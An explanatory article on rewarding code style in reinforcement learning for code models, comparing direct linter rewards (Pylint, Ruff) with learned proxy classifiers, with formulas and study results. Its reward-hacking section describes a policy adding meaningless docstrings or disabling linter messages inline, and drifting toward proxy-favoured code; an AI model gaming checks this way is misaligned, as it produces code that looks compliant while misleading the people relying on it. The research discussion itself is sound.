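# Learned proxy rewards for code style and linting compliance in code generation

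## Linters, style rules and reinforcement learning from rewards

A linter is a program that checks source code against fixed rules without running it. Programmers use linters to catch unused imports, undocumented functions, overly long lines, and a fair number of bugs. Pylint and Ruff check Python, and ESLint checks JavaScript and TypeScript. Linters are a type of static analyser, a class of tools that also includes security scanners and duplicate code detectors.

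Researchers also use linters to train language models to write code. In reinforcement learning, a model produces programs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards the kind of program that earned more. The reward can come from a linter or from a learned proxy, which is a second model trained to predict the linter's output and used in its place during training. Whether the proxy is worth using, and whether either reward leads to better code, depends on details of how linters and training work.

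### How a linter works

Pylint parses a file into an abstract syntax tree, applies rules to the tree, and reports each breach under a fixed message (Abbassi, da Silva and colleagues, 2025). The tree represents the program's structure. For example, a file may contain an import and a function definition, and the function definition contains arguments and a body, down to single names and numbers. A rule is a short piece of code that visits certain nodes and tests a condition. Users can add their own rules. In *ReCatcher*, a framework for comparing code written by two language models, Abbassi and colleagues added one that looks for an `if` statement that only returns `True` or `False`.

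Each reported breach is a finding, with a location and usually a severity. Take this file, `orders.py`:

```python
"""Helpers for order totals."""
import math

def order_total(items, tax_rate):
    subtotal = sum(item["price"] * item["quantity"] for item in items if item["quantity"] > 0 and not item["free"])
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

Pylint's rules produce three findings for it:

```
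orders.py:6:0: C0301: Line too long (115/100) (line-too-long)
orders.py:5:0: C0116: Missing function or method docstring (missing-function-docstring)
orders.py:2:0: W0611: Unused import math (unused-import)
```

The numbers after the file name give the line and column. A docstring is a short explanation at the top of a Python file, class or function. This file has one, but its function does not. The 100-character limit is the one shown in the sample output of the Software Sustainability Institute's *2.4 Advanced Linting Features*, a lesson for research programmers.

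The letter in each code gives the severity. In Pylint's tutorial, C stands for a breach of convention, R for code that needs refactoring, W for a Python-specific problem, E for a probable bug, and F for a failure that stopped Pylint itself. The function above is untidy, but it runs. Misspelling `tax_rate` as `taxrate` on the last line would make it crash when called. Under the definitions in Pylint's list of messages, that typo would add two findings, an E0602 for the undefined variable and a W0613 for the now unused argument `tax_rate`.

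### Layout, scope and configuration

Layout rules cover line length, trailing spaces, indentation and the newline at the end of a file. A linter can check most of them from the text alone, and it can check the length of each line separately.

Detecting an unused import takes more work. The linter has to record every name that the file defines and every place that reads a name, then match the two lists. A single call to `math.floor` anywhere in `orders.py` would remove the finding on line 2. The linter finds undefined names by looking for names that are read but never defined. Other rules also depend on the order in which statements run. Pylint, for example, flags a variable that the program may read before it has a value because only one branch of an `if` assigns it. Rules about scope and data flow therefore depend on lines that can be far apart, and a model that predicts the linter's verdict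 has to learn that dependence from examples.

Each project also makes many choices for itself, such as the line limit, naming patterns and the maximum number of arguments to a function. Astral's linter, Ruff, lets projects select or ignore rules by code. A sample configuration in its documentation enables every rule whose code begins with E or F except F401, which flags unused imports. With those settings, Ruff reports one finding in `orders.py`, the overlong line, while Pylint reports three. A line of 95 characters exceeds Ruff's default limit of 88 but is within Pylint's limit.

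Upgrading a linter can change its findings even when the code and configuration stay the same. In July 2026 Astral released version 0.16 of Ruff, which enables 413 rules by default, up from 59 in earlier versions. Willison (2026) reported in *Ruff v0.16.0* that automated checks on his projects had begun to fail because he had not pinned the Ruff version, although his code had not changed since the week before. Compliance therefore means having no findings under a stated rule set, configuration and linter version. A learned proxy trained on labels from one release reflects that release's definition of compliance.

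### What a pass/fail verdict discards

Compliance is a yes-or-no property, so it is easy to turn into a reward that gives 1 to a program with no findings and 0 to any other. This reward does not reflect the number of findings or their severity. `orders.py`, the misspelt version that crashes, and a file with forty findings all score 0.

Pylint's exit code, the number it returns when it finishes, shows which severities occurred but not how often. According to Pylint's *Messages*, each category has its own bit (1 for fatal, 2 for error, 4 for warning, and so on). A properly graded reward has to use the list of findings, as in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), where a Pylint-based reward runs from 0 to 1.

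### Reinforcement learning for a code model

The policy is the code-writing model being trained. A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request for a function that totals an order with tax. The policy writes a program one token at a time (a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol). It draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce different programs. A reward function scores the finished program, and the policy learns from this score without having to be shown a correct answer. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens more probable if their program scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse.

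The common training methods compare a program's reward with a baseline, the reward expected, and differ mainly in where they get that baseline. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, gives proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as typical of the methods used in most of that work. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. In the simplest case, the advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO also limits the size of each update, so one lucky program cannot change the policy very much. It compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated the program, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further gains nothing.

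Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the critic. It draws a group of *G* programs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give the advantage of program *i*, whose reward is *r<sub>i</sub>*, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

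Suppose four programs sampled for one prompt under GRPO earn rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and the policy moves towards the first program and away from the last. If the reward is instead pass/fail and all four programs have at least one finding, every reward and every advantage is 0. The policy then learns nothing about style from that prompt, even if one program had a single overlong line and another had thirty faults. The advantages are also all 0 when all four programs pass.

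PPO and GRPO commonly come with a further restraint, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. The trainer multiplies the divergence by a constant β and subtracts it. With *c* for the probability ratio described above, and with Robeyns and Aitchison's settings for the band, each token contributes

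$$\min\left(c\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(c,\ 0.8,\ 1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

to the quantity that training tries to increase. The clip restrains a single update, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance travelled over many updates. Robeyns and Aitchison set β at 0.001, a fairly loose leash. For a style reward the penalty has a particular use: a limit on line length gives the policy no reason to go on writing sensible programs, whereas staying near the reference model gives it some.

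A single score for the whole program also doesn't identify which tokens raised or lowered it. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) presents a PPO framework with a Ruff-based reward. It applies the linter component at every token, while the standard implementation used for comparison applies the score only at the last token.

### Reward models, proxies and reward hacking

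Masud and colleagues separate rewards that come from a deterministic tool, such as a compiler, test suite or analyser, from those that come from a learned evaluator, whose scores may drift as models change. A direct linter reward, which comes from running the linter on each generated program, is of the first kind. A learned proxy for a linter is a reward model, meaning a trained model that gives outputs numerical scores for use in training. It is an unusual reward model because the linter it imitates is still available, so anyone who doubts a score can check it by running the linter.

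"Proxy" can also mean any measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. A linter is already a proxy in this broader sense, because programmers want code that other people can read and change, and the linter's rules capture part of that. A learned proxy for a linter is therefore two steps from the goal, and either step can introduce errors.

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a policy could fix the missing docstring in `orders.py` by adding one that consists of the word "Function.", which would satisfy both Pylint's rule against missing docstrings and its separate rule against empty ones but give the reader no information. Pylint also lets programmers disable a message from within the code, and a policy that writes the code could do the same. Both methods exploit gaps between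 the linter and good code. A learned proxy adds another gap, because the policy may drift towards programs that the proxy scores highly but the linter would reject.

A successful hack and a real improvement both raise the reward, so telling them apart requires a second measurement that was not used in training. Robeyns and Aitchison used human annotators, who compared pairs of programs, one from a model trained with a quality reward and one from a model trained without it. The annotators chose the better program without knowing which model had written each one.

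Style is seldom the only goal, and the update needs a single reward for each program. A trainer can use a weighted sum of the style reward and a reward for passing tests, or a correctness gate that gives the style reward only when the code parses or passes its tests. Without one of these, a very short program that does nothing can score well because it has few places to break a rule.

### Why style became a training target

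Reinforcement learning for code has mostly rewarded programs for passing tests. Robeyns and Aitchison object that this reward does not account for maintainability. In the sample file, for example, removing `import math` does not change what `order_total` returns, so a test of its output cannot detect the change. Kadam (2026) makes the same point in *Beyond Passing Tests*, citing an older count in which 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions had style or maintainability issues.

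*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes) by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. The researchers ran Pylint, ESLint and the security analyser Semgrep on the affected files before and after each commit, and found that the assistants had introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Unused imports made up 6.3% of the Python issues. Of the issues the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository.

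Only about 9% of the commits introduced any issue, but those commits averaged 17.5 issues each, a count that a pass/fail verdict discards. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported issues by hand and found that about 86% were real. The assistants' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), so the study does not show that AI is making repositories untidier overall. It does show that assistants still introduce many issues, long after they began passing tests routinely.

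Unlike the study above, *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compares model-written code with code by professional programmers. It found significantly more smell violations per solution in the model-written code, with more on harder tasks. The comparison assumes the detection tools work equally well on both kinds of code, which nobody had checked by hand.

Researchers who accept that style deserves its own reward disagree about where that reward should come from. Some would run the linter itself, since it checks its own rules exactly. Others would train a classifier on the linter's labels and use its score instead. A third group considers linter compliance too low a target. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes reward models that learn readability and idiomatic style from human preferences, because fixed rules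 often miss these qualities. They also disagree about how closely a learned proxy follows the linter once the policy's code begins to change, and how readily models game each kind of reward.

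## The case for using the linter itself as the reward

Anyone who wants to train a policy on a linter's rules already has the linter and can compute the reward from its findings. A learned proxy is meant only to reproduce that reward, so it can at best match it, and any difference is an error.

The linter is also fast. Robeyns and Aitchison's scorer runs Pylint and several other analysers in parallel and takes well under a second per program. It needs neither tests nor a reference solution, so any prompt that asks for code can be used for training. The rules are also easy to change. When a project drops a rule or moves to a new release of Ruff, the trainer edits a configuration file. With a learned proxy, the trainer would have to relabel the training programs and retrain the proxy.

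Masud and colleagues similarly recommend basing the reward on running a compiler or test suite when one can check the code. Their advice concerns whether code works, but the same reasoning applies to style. If a linter is available and fast, a learned proxy needs some other advantage to be worth using.

Small errors in a learned proxy can also have large effects under GRPO. Suppose four programs are equally clean, so the linter reward gives each of them 0.5 and every advantage is zero. A proxy that is off by a hundredth or two might score them 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.012, the advantages are roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The policy then moves strongly towards a program that is no cleaner than the others. Noise of this size hardly matters if the reward also includes tests and the programs differ on them. It matters most late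 in training, when the programs in a group have become alike.

### Turning findings into a number

The crudest conversion is pass/fail. With *N* for the number of findings,

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Pylint also prints a score out of 10. Its default formula weights errors five times as heavily as other findings and divides by the number of statements:

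$$s = \max\left(0,\ 10 - 10\cdot\frac{5n_E + n_W + n_R + n_C}{S}\right), \qquad r = \frac{s}{10}$$

*S* is the number of statements, and the four counts are errors, warnings, refactoring messages and convention violations. A fatal message sets the score to 0. The score measures the density of findings, so a long file can have more findings than a short one and still score higher.

Robeyns and Aitchison count findings without regard to length. Their scorer gives each finding a severity and adds up the weights:

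$$W = 0.5\,n_{\text{info}} + 1.0\,n_{\text{low}} + 2.5\,n_{\text{medium}} + 5.0\,n_{\text{high}} + 10.0\,n_{\text{critical}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

The file `orders.py` from the previous section shows how the three formulas differ. It has four statements (the import, the function definition, the assignment and the return) and three findings. For the last column, suppose the scorer treats conventions and warnings as low severity and errors as high.

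| Program | Pass/fail | Pylint score ÷ 10 | 1/(1+*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.py`, three findings | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The version with `taxrate` misspelt, five findings | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A file of 40 statements with the same three findings as `orders.py` | 0 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Any file with no findings | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On short programs, the Pylint score reaches its minimum quickly. A single error or four convention violations is enough to bring a four-statement file to 0. When every program in a group scores 0, the score is no more informative than pass/fail. The severity-weighted formula never reaches 0, but it flattens as findings accumulate. Removing the last low-severity finding raises the reward by 0.5, while going from ten such findings to nine raises it by less than 0.01. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this flatness does little harm when style is the only reward.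 If the trainer adds a test reward, however, the differences in style reward between programs with many findings become almost negligible in comparison.

### One group under GRPO

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one prompt, with *W* equal to 1, 2, 2.5 and 5. All of them have findings, so a pass/fail reward again gives the policy nothing to learn from. Under 1/(1+*W*) the same programs give a usable signal:

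| *W* | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | 1/(1+*W*) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +1.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −1.29 |

The mean reward is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.12. The policy becomes more likely to generate the cleanest program and less likely to generate the worst, while the probabilities of the two in between barely change.

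A formula can compute a graded score from a linter's list of findings without any training. This weakens one reason for choosing a learned proxy over a linter, which is that the proxy's score is continuous while the linter's verdict is yes or no.

### Penalising the tokens responsible

GRPO in this form applies one advantage to every token in a program. The cleanest of the four programs above still has a linter finding, so the update makes the tokens that caused it more probable along with the rest.

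A linter gives the location of each finding, so a trainer can do better. In a simple version, each finding *f* has a weight *w<sub>f</sub>* and covers a set of tokens *T<sub>f</sub>*, and the trainer spreads the penalty over that set:

$$r_t = -\sum_{f\,:\,t \in T_f} \frac{w_f}{|T_f|}$$

PPO can use such a reward directly, because it computes a token's advantage from the rewards at that token and after it. The penalty for an offending line therefore doesn't affect the advantages of tokens after the line, but it still affects those of earlier tokens. The critic has to learn how much of the penalty was already predictable when the policy wrote those earlier tokens.

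The location of a linter warning does not always identify its cause. For the overlong line in `orders.py`, the trainer can penalise the tokens beyond column 100. The missing docstring has no tokens to penalise, and Pylint reports it at the line that defines the function. Penalising the line with the unused import will usually train the policy correctly, though the policy could also have fixed the warning by using the import.

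*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* takes the token-level approach with Ruff. It maps feedback on the finished program back to the tokens that produced it, and combines the linter with syntax checks, data-flow checks and tests. After training, the first-attempt pass rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model rose by 19 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In a second experiment, on programs that control a simulated robot, execution failures fell by 51%.

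Neither figure is strong evidence about the linter's effect. In the experiment on general Python code, Ruff's score had a weight of 0.1 in the total reward and passing tests had 0.7. In the robot experiment, the linter again had 0.1 and the simulator had 0.8. The 19-point gain is also measured against the untrained model, so it combines the effects of the tests, the linter and the token-level mapping. The paper shows that training with a reward that includes a linter term can make code work better, but the tests probably account for most of the improvement.

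*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a similar reward for coding agents, which edit existing files over many steps. A language server supplies an editor with error messages and definitions while someone types. The proposed reward scores each step using the server's diagnostics and checks on whether an edit is safe to apply. The method also stores the server's output in a deterministic form, so a researcher can replay it later and get the same reward. A direct linter reward allows the same kind of audit if the trainer records the linter's version and configuration.

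### A quality reward on three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison provide the best direct evidence that rewarding an analyser's verdict improves code. They trained three open models with GRPO: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B, where the last figure gives the size in billions of parameters. Each program's reward was

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

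The format term rewards a single well-formed code block, the correctness term is the share of unit tests passed, and the quality term is the 1/(1+*W*) score. The control models had the same training without the quality term.

The training set contained 200 Python problems. Robeyns and Aitchison found standard benchmarks too simple to separate good code from bad, since a short algorithmic puzzle gives a model little opportunity to mishandle a password or an exception. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new problems instead, each with starter code, a reference solution and tests. The results on held-out problems were as follows:

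| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality scores rose for all three models, as expected, since the models were trained on that same score. Blind human comparisons of Qwen's solutions are more informative. Annotators preferred the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). In one published pair, the control model imports `math` without using it and wraps a sum in an error handler, while the other model leaves out the import, adds type hints and returns early when the input is empty.

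So the policy was not merely exploiting its scorer, at least for Qwen. The annotators did not compare outputs from Llama or OLMo. Qwen's correctness also rose by 12 points, and annotators may have preferred its programs because they noticed fewer bugs. The scorer also goes beyond linting, combining Pylint with the security scanner Bandit, the type checker Mypy, the complexity tool Radon and custom checks. The type hints in the published example probably come more from Mypy than from any style rule.

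OLMo's correctness fell from 0.305 to 0.217, a loss of more than a quarter, yet the paper concludes that quality improved without any degradation in correctness. The text mentions the gains for Qwen and Llama but not OLMo's drop.

The weights are a plausible explanation. A program with no findings that fails every test scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. Whenever *W* exceeds 1.5, the reward ranks a program that passes every test below one that fails them all but has no findings. A stronger model can often improve both terms together, but OLMo, the smallest of the three, passed the fewest tests to begin with, and reducing its linter findings may have been the easier way to raise its reward.

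This fault comes from the weights, so a learned proxy with the same weights would share it. The obvious fix is a correctness gate based on tests, under which the lint-clean program that fails its tests receives 0.2 and ranks last. Masud and colleagues describe a method that applies such a gate to a different signal, rewarding a model's reasoning only when the resulting code runs correctly. However, on problems the policy almost never solves, no program passes the gate, so the quality reward disappears where tests already give no signal.

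Researchers have built similar rewards from other static analysers. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* covers both security and maintainability. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a security score, computed from Bandit's findings, to a functional score. It gives partial credit for function because the functional score would otherwise provide too little signal. A program that runs but prints nothing earns more than one that does not parse, and one that matches some of the expected output earns more still. Its training results come only from a pilot.

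### Pylint's score against unit tests

A linter reward might even help with correctness. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues compared five rewards: whether the output contained any code, whether the code parsed, its Pylint score, its similarity to a reference solution, and the share of tests it passed. The Pylint reward was the score divided by 10. They kept the Pylint version and rule set fixed so that the reward did not shift during training. Code that failed to parse received no reward, since Pylint is unreliable on such code.

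Two of the four models were diffusion models, which start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many passes, in no fixed order, whereas most language models write from left to right. After training on hard problems, one of them, DiffuCoder, solved 53.9% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, when the reward came from tests, and 67.1% when it came from Pylint. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, the figures were 14.9% and 15.5%. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed, which favours consistent models.

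The GRPO example suggests why. On a hard problem, nearly every attempt fails every test, so the rewards are all close to 0 and the policy has little to learn from. But the Pylint score still varies among failed attempts, and some of what it measures, such as undefined names, directly affects whether a program can run.

The Pylint reward beat the test reward on three of the four models, and for some of the left-to-right models it cut training time by up to half. That is a strong result for a reward computed without running the code. But several details in the study make it hard to attribute the gain to Pylint's rules.

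- A reward for merely producing some code took DiffuCoder to 65.2% on HumanEval, less than two points below the Pylint reward.
- The test reward also did well with a little help. When the trainer revealed the first half of a correct solution during training, DiffuCoder reached 68.9% on HumanEval with tests as the reward. Its low score without hints therefore reflects a shortage of successful attempts more than a defect in tests as a judge.
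- On Dream-Coder, the other diffusion model, the Pylint reward gained less: 70.9% against 69.1% on HumanEval, and 4.0% against 3.6% on LiveCodeBench. A reward for parsing alone reached 7.7% on LiveCodeBench.
- Results swung widely between similar settings. With random hints covering three quarters of the solution, the Pylint reward left DiffuCoder at 32.1% on HumanEval. All runs used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

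Combining rewards did not reliably help either. When Ouyang and colleagues added the format, parsing and Pylint rewards to the test reward, DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9% to 10.8%. Each training step took only about 1% longer. In the training curves, the total reward rose mainly through the easy components while the test reward stayed low. Something similar may have happened to OLMo, and this result supports the same conclusion about weights.

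The benchmarks in this study measure whether programs pass tests, not whether the Pylint reward produced code that people find easier to read. Robeyns and Aitchison's 159 comparisons are better evidence on readability, even though their scorer is broader.

### Slow analysers and unfinished code

Pylint and similar tools finish in under a second on a short program, but some static analysers trace data through a whole program and take much longer. Many analysers also expect complete code. This is acceptable if the trainer scores only finished programs, because a program cut off by the length limit will usually fail to parse and earn 0. Giving feedback while the model is still writing requires a tool that can handle incomplete code. A learned model looks attractive for this because it will return a score for any text.

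One reply comes from security work by Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026), who built an analyser that reads partial programs and used it to correct a diffusion model's code during generation (*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*). They did not train the model on the analyser's output, so their results bear on how fast and useful such a tool can be but do not test it as a reward.

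The analyser replaces each blank position with a made-up name such as `__hole_3__`, so that a tolerant parser can still build a syntax tree. It then adds approximate links for execution order and data flow. It searches the resulting graph for paths that carry untrusted input to a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, without first making the input safe. It also looks for unsafe patterns that are visible before the data flow is complete. The rules come from existing tools: CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. The analyser runs only after the model has filled in enough of the program for the graph to be meaningful.

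When the system finds a fault, it blanks out the offending tokens and has the model fill them in again, with a short hint about the safe alternative. If something is missing, such as an input check, the system inserts new blanks at a suitable place. This works well for a missing docstring, where there is no token to penalize. The method needs a model that can revise what it has already written, which a left-to-right model can do only by starting again from the fault.

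Shao and colleagues also tried the original tools in place of their own analyser, on 150 security-related prompts:

| Analyser | Secure programs | Secure and working programs | Added time per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 14.7% | – |
| Bandit | 62.7% | 17.3% | 36% |
| Semgrep | 62.7% | 17.3% | 288% |
| CodeQL | 54.7% | 14.7% | timed out |
| Partial-program analyser | 80.7% | 24.7% | 6.1% |

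Generation without an analyser took about 10 seconds per program, so Semgrep added roughly 29 seconds and the new analyser 0.6. The objection about slow tools therefore holds for Semgrep and CodeQL when they run repeatedly during generation. It is weaker for training on finished programs, because the tool runs only once per program and spare processors can score a whole group at the same time.

The same paper allows a rough comparison of compute with a learned scorer. To steer programs towards passing their tests, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict test results, because the results themselves provide no gradient for individual tokens. Each pass through the model, including the backward step that computes the gradient, took about 50 milliseconds on a GPU. The partial-program analyser made seven calls in 46 milliseconds on one CPU core. A proxy that only returned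 a score would skip the backward step, and a smaller one would be faster still, but a learned proxy would not necessarily use less compute than the analyser.

Shao and colleagues considered a learned detector for the security rules and decided against it. They had 258 labelled prompts across two benchmarks, too few to train a detector for several languages, and training on them would have leaked the evaluation data. These reasons were good in their setting, but they don't apply to a learned proxy for style, because anyone can label a million files overnight by running Pylint on them.

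They also accept some false alarms, since an unnecessary correction mostly wastes time. False alarms do more harm when the analyser supplies the reward, because training will teach the policy to avoid any harmless construction that the analyser consistently flags.

Unfinished code would produce many such false alarms under ordinary style rules. Halfway through `orders.py`, `import math` is unused until the policy writes a line that uses it. An exact tool with fixed rules can detect that this line is missing, but it can't predict whether the policy will write it later.

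## The case for training a classifier to stand in for the linter

A learned model can score an unfinished program by guessing what the policy will write next. A classifier trained on unfinished programs might learn that a file that imports `math` and then handles prices usually leaves the import unused, and give it a low score at the halfway point. But PPO's critic already makes this kind of prediction, and it can do so when the final reward comes from the linter. A learned proxy is therefore worth using only if it has some advantage over the linter in scoring finished programs.

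### The recipe

1. Draw programs from the policy, ideally several per prompt, so that the classifier trains on the kind of code it will later have to score.
2. Run the linter on each program and store its verdict or score as the label.
3. Balance the labels, so that compliant and non-compliant programs are about equally common.
4. Copy a language model, replace the output layer that covers the whole vocabulary with one that produces a single number, and train the copy to predict the label.
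5. Test it on prompts it has not seen, freeze it, and use its output as the reward in PPO or GRPO.

The loss in step 4 depends on the label. For a pass/fail label *y* the model outputs a probability *p* of compliance and trains on cross-entropy. For a graded score *s* it outputs an estimate *ŝ* and trains on squared error:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right], \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = (s-\hat{s})^2$$

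Cross-entropy is hard on confident mistakes. If a program is compliant, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.01 costs 4.6.

Balancing the training data matters because one label is usually much more common than the other. If 95% of the policy's programs have a finding, a classifier that always predicts "non-compliant" is 95% accurate but useless as a reward, because it gives every program the same score. The usual fix is to randomly discard examples of the more common label until the two labels are equally common.

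This has a side effect. A classifier trained on a half-and-half mixture overstates how often the policy's code is compliant. With π for the true share of compliant programs and *p<sub>b</sub>* for the classifier's output after balanced training, the corrected probability *p* satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_b}{1-p_b}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When only 5% of programs are compliant, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.05 probability of compliance. Correcting for this preserves the programs' ranking but changes the gaps between their scores, which GRPO's advantages depend on.

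### What a probability adds to pass/fail

When every program in a group fails the linter, a classifier's scores for them will almost always differ slightly, which gives the policy a training signal that a pass/fail reward cannot. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) makes a similar suggestion about tests, which it calls hypothetical. Two ways of computing a Fibonacci number may pass the same tests and earn the same reward, but a learned critic might come to score the better one higher.

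The argument is weaker than it looks for a linter, because a linter is deterministic. The correct label for any program is exactly 0 or 1, so a perfect classifier would reproduce the pass/fail reward. Every value in between reflects the classifier's uncertainty about whether the program has any findings, not how many it has or how severe they are.

Suppose the policy writes two programs. (The probabilities here are invented.)

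| Program | Linter verdict | Classifier's probability of compliance | 1/(1+*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one unused import, of a kind common in the training data | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| B: five low-severity breaches of a rare naming rule | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The classifier's training data includes thousands of unused imports, so it predicts with high confidence that A fails. The data has few examples of the naming rule, so the prediction for B is uncertain. In a GRPO group of these two programs, B gets an advantage of +1 and A gets −1, which moves the policy towards B even though B has more findings. The severity-weighted score would move the policy towards A.

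Uncertainty and severity are often correlated. A file with forty findings gives the classifier forty chances to detect one, so the file will usually score lower than one with a single overlong line. This gradation is a by-product, though, and it shrinks as the classifier improves. A regressor trained on 1/(1+*W*) would give a sounder gradation, but its label is already a graded reward.

### Earlier critics and discriminators

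Researchers trained models to predict a checker's verdict well before anyone applied the idea to style. In most of that work, the reward still used the real checker, and the learned model served another purpose.

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a critic to predict which of four outcomes a program would have: a compile error, a runtime error, a failed test or a pass. The reward came from actually running the program, and was −1, −0.6, −0.3 or 1 respectively. The critic decided how much each token counted. At every token it gave a probability to the outcome that had in fact occurred, and training scaled that token's update by the probability:

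$$\left(r(W) - r(W_b)\right)\,\hat{q}_t\,\nabla\log p(w_t)$$

*W* is the sampled program, *W<sub>b</sub>* is a baseline program that the model writes by always taking its most likely token, and *q̂<sub>t</sub>* is the critic's probability. With the critic, a 770-million-parameter model solved 2.20% of APPS, a set of competition-style problems, at the first attempt, compared with 1.62% without it and 1.64% with a fixed rule that gave later tokens steadily less weight. The critic helped even though it was right only a little over 75% of the time in the version whose accuracy Le and colleagues report. A critic's mistakes do less damage when it weights a true reward than they would if its output were the reward. *Dr. Boot* (2025) identifies a drawback of this line of work, which is that a second model must be trained and then also run during generation.

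Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, came closer to a learned stand-in. Their system, CompCoder, uses PPO with a reward of 1 if a Python program compiles and −1 if it does not. It also has a discriminator, a small network attached to the generator's last layer. The compiler labels the generator's five likeliest programs for each input, and the discriminator learns to predict those labels while the generator trains alongside it. When the system is in use, the discriminator picks the candidate with the best predicted chance of compiling. The researchers tested each part by having the model complete the last 25 tokens of a function:

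| Version | Completions that compile |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator only | 46.8% |
| With discriminator during training | 64.9% |
| With compiler reward | 76.5% |
| With both | 83.1% |
| With both, and the discriminator choosing the output | 94.5% |

The discriminator clearly helped during training, but as an extra training task for the generator, not as a source of reward. The compiler could have matched or beaten the discriminator's gain at the end, from 83.1% to 94.5%, because running the compiler on all five candidates finds one that compiles if one exists.

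*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLCF, which divides the reward between an exact tool and a learned one. RLCF first tries to compile the generated Java program. If that fails, the policy receives −1 at the location of the first error. RLCF also penalises unused variables, which makes it the closest of the precursors to linting. If the program compiles, a discriminator compares it with a reference solution, without being told which is which, and the policy receives a higher reward the more its program resembles the reference.

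When trained with only the compiler's feedback, the policy wrote code that passed every static check but made no sense, and with only the discriminator's, it wrote code that looked like the reference but contained trivial errors. Using both raised the share of problems that CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, solved at the first attempt from 4.17% to 6.32%. Rewarding compilation alone, with an adapted version of CodeRL, left that share at 4.15%, although it raised the compilation rate almost as much. Jain and colleagues used the compiler to check compilation and the discriminator to help judge whether the program does what the prompt asks, which no tool could determine without tests.

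Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*, applied the same division to speed. For competition problems with tests, they ran the code and rewarded it by its speed relative to the median human submission, so that a correct program twice as fast as the median earned 1. For about 10,000 synthetic samples without runtime data, they used a model trained on pairs of fast and slow solutions. The model scored the faster program higher in 93% of held-out pairs. Most of these pairs were easy, however, because the fast program came from the five fastest submissions and the slow one from the slower half.

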